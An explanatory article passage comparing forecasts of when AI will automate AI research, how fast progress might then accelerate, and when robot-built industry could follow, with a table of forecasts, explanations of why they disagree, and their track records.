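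Making overall progress 1.7 times as fast would require making every employee more than 1.7 times as productive, because progress also depends on chips, and more productive employees don't increase the number of chips.

All the authors now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down significantly. At that point, a company would rather have AI alone than a team of the world's best researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

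They used several methods to reach these dates. Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement in a straight line gives July or September 2027. Anthropic's figures on how much of its research Claude leads suggest late 2027, and employees' reports of their own productivity suggest mid-2028. The earliest date came from the group's own model. They ran many simulated futures and kept only those in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026. In half of these, the superhuman researcher arrived by February 2027. When they also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the dates moved later, because progress was accelerating more slowly in the remaining futures.

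The agreement between the routes is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them use information from one company. The February date is especially shaky because it comes from the small minority of simulated futures that matched the evidence, in a model that had just made a large error. The authors looked for the cause of that error but reached no strong conclusion. They also published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain mistakes, though they doubted these would change the main results.

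More importantly, METR was unsure of its own estimate. It would not have been surprised if progress was only 1.3 times as fast as before. If AI caused 80 percent of that speedup, AI alone made progress about 1.2 times as fast, which is the figure the forecasters used for May. METR also saw no sign that a shortage of computing power, data or new algorithms would stop progress over the next 12 months. But Infobae reports that METR had no confidence in this conclusion and that its understanding of these obstacles changed several times during the study.

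### How fast would progress become?

Chan and colleagues are more cautious about dates, although they include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, whose companies are automating research. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are also co-authors. The paper cites tentative extrapolations in which AI automates months-long research projects by mid-2028. Chan and colleagues expect much more automation over the next few years and think full automation in that time should be taken seriously, but they give no date for an intelligence explosion.

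They estimate that after full automation, software improvements at the current pace would expand the AI workforce 100-fold within months or years. The number of US researchers took seven decades to grow that much. They also calculate that progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. At that rate, a year's worth of today's progress would take about five weeks.

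Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts more broadly that AI would produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. The calculation begins when AI does as much research as all human researchers combined. In early 2025, AI's research effort was growing about 25-fold a year, because the computing power needed to run a model of a given ability was falling tenfold a year and the supply of chips to run it was growing 2.5-fold. Human research effort was growing about 4 percent a year. If AI and people each contribute one unit of effort at the start, a year later AI contributes 25 units and people still contribute about one, so total effort has risen 13-fold.

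Technology would advance more slowly than research effort grows, because discoveries get harder and experiments take time. Forethought expects mathematics and computer science to speed up more than drug development or particle physics. Chan and colleagues say even a superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because laboratories, suppliers of special materials and regulators might all cause delays. If so, a superintelligence could exist for years before it reshaped much land.

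### When would the factories follow?

Most forecasts don't cover when self-replicating industry would arrive or how fast it would grow. The AI Futures Project's model leaves out faster chip research and any unusual increase in chip production, though Lifland shortened his personal forecast of the later stages to account for both. In Forethought's podcast on the physical world, Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for an economy that eventually doubles every week, but the episode summary gives no date.

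The industrial estimates can be added to the software ones, although nobody has shown that the two are compatible. If AI could do all white-collar work by the end of 2027 and robots could do all physical work by the end of 2029, Binder's estimate of four to five years for the first doubling of electricity output would put that doubling between late 2033 and late 2034. If robots took until the end of 2039, the doubling would come ten years later, even if AI had been superintelligent since 2028.

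Forecasts of economic growth avoid this problem because they cover the whole economy. They range from almost no change in growth by 2040, in Jones and Tonetti's slower scenario, to growth of 30 percent a year or more, in Bayesian Investor's forecast.

The table puts the main forecasts side by side, including earlier ones for comparison.

| Forecast | Condition assumed | What it includes | Date or speed | Published |
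|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson | Machines become able to do most jobs | Whole economy, in simplified form | Growth at least ten times faster; no date | 2001 |
| Davidson | AI's abilities depend on effective compute | Software, chip research and investment | About 3 years from 20 percent to all cognitive tasks | 2023 |
| AI Impacts survey | Science continues without disruption | Researchers' opinions, with no model | Even chance that machines beat people at every task by 2047 | 2024 |
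| GATE | Investors spend what the model finds best | Software, chips and the economy; no separate robots | Growth well above modern rates before full automation | 2025 |
| Forethought | AI matches human research effort and trends continue | Technology in general | A century of progress in under 10 years | March 2025 |
| *AI 2027* | Companies and governments race | Software, then robots and factories | Superintelligence in late 2027; a million robots a month by mid-2028 | April 2025 |
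| Jones and Tonetti | Machines improve at their past pace, or as fast as computers | Whole economy | Incomes 13 percent higher in 2060, or growth near 10 percent a year by 2040 | March 2026 |
| Bayesian Investor | Automation comes earlier than Jones allows for | Whole economy | Growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040 | 2026 |
| Denain and Rivière | Robots can do most manual work from the end of 2027 | Robot production run by people | 5 to 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 is plausible | 2026 |
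| Binder | Robots and AI can do all work | All American industry | Electricity output doubles in 4 to 5 years, then faster | 2026 |
| Lifland and colleagues | Development goes as fast as technology allows | Software | Automated coder between November 2027 and January 2030 (three medians) | August 2026 |
| Chan and colleagues | For the speed: full automation, high returns and no other bottleneck | Software | Projects of months automated by mid-2028; progress ten times faster 1.5 years after full automation | September 2026 |
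| Lifland and colleagues | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Mainly software | Superhuman AI researcher probably in 2027 | November 2026 |

### Why the forecasts differ so much

Some of the disagreement is only about terminology. Chan and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" to mean years of progress made in months or less. Cunningham and colleagues, writing in the same month, reserve the term for capabilities that become infinite in finite time. If progress became ten times faster and stayed at that speed, it would count as an explosion under the first definition but not the second. Cunningham and colleagues also point out that AI could become capable of doing all AI research before that research is actually automated, because companies might adopt the technology slowly or regulators might object.

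Wording matters just as much in surveys. In 2023, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published AI papers. Their combined answers gave an even chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047. For every *occupation*, the date was 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the 69-year gap shows how imprecise such dates are. A terraforming AI would need machines that could do nearly every job in industry, and it's unclear which date is the better guide to when that will be possible.

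Forecasters also disagree about the returns to research, and few can rule out values on either side of 1. The "toy model" by Davidson that Lifland and colleagues used in November predicts superintelligence in around a year, but only if software improvements can speed themselves up without more chips. If they can't, forecasts based on software alone are too fast, and the speed of building chip factories matters much earlier.

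The forecasts also differ because of delays. Ord argues that models of an intelligence explosion have neglected the time each turn of the loop takes. In August, the AI Futures Project changed its model to include the time needed to train a new AI with each set of improvements, which made very fast takeoffs less likely in the model. Construction takes far longer than retraining, so it makes sense that Binder expects the first doubling of electricity output to take four to five years, while software forecasts are measured in months.

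Most of these forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. The AI Impacts survey asked researchers to suppose that science would continue undisrupted, and the AI Futures Project's dates assume development at full speed. Such forecasts can't show how likely development is to continue at that speed. Developers have paused or postponed some work in 2026. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the Anthropic chief executive's call for a voluntary slowdown, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump opposed it. Lifland and colleagues want the whole industry to pause. If it did, their date would pass without a superhuman researcher, and nobody could tell whether they had been right about the technology.

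Restraint could affect the industrial stage even more. In *AI 2027*, factories are built quickly partly because governments waive the usual permits in special zones. Without those zones, the factories would have to go through the same planning rules as any power plant or mine.

### How have earlier forecasts done?

*AI 2027* is unusually easy to grade because it made so many specific predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored the pace of each measurable one, where 1 means on schedule. In February, they judged that progress was at about 65 percent of the predicted speed and that most of the events the scenario described were on track. At that pace, the rise from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of falling within 2027. Preliminary figures in July raised the estimate to about 75 percent, and the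 August update put it between 70 and 90 percent.

These averages mix measures that matter to the loop with others that matter less. Benchmark scores and data centre construction did fairly well against the scenario. AI's speedup of research, which matters most for self-improvement, was at first only 17 percent of what the scenario predicted. By November, Lifland and colleagues thought it was five months ahead of the scenario. The change reflects both real progress and better information, since METR had access to unreleased models that outsiders could not test.

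The acceleration also surprised other close observers. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi recalls that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. METR's team also had not expected a substantial acceleration. Thezvi was less surprised, because AI companies had been saying much the same thing for months.

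Larger groups of experts have tended to expect AI progress later than it came. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, people with strong forecasting records gave a 2.3 percent chance that AI would reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and AI experts gave 8.6 percent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that score in July 2025. In AI Impacts' surveys, the forecast date for machines that can do every task moved from 2060 to 2047 in one year.

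Forecasters have been predicting dates that are too early for at least as long. In 1962, Good guessed that ultraintelligent machines would arrive by 1978, which was wrong by decades. The AI Futures Project has erred both ways within a year, moving its dates later in December 2025 and then earlier three times. Revising often is a reasonable response to new evidence, but it means the November forecast could change again with the next report.

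The industrial forecasts have almost no track record yet. The robot economy forecast in *AI 2027* is not due until 2028. Binder's doubling times and Denain and Rivière's production figures start from robots that can do most or all physical work, so nobody can test them until such robots exist.
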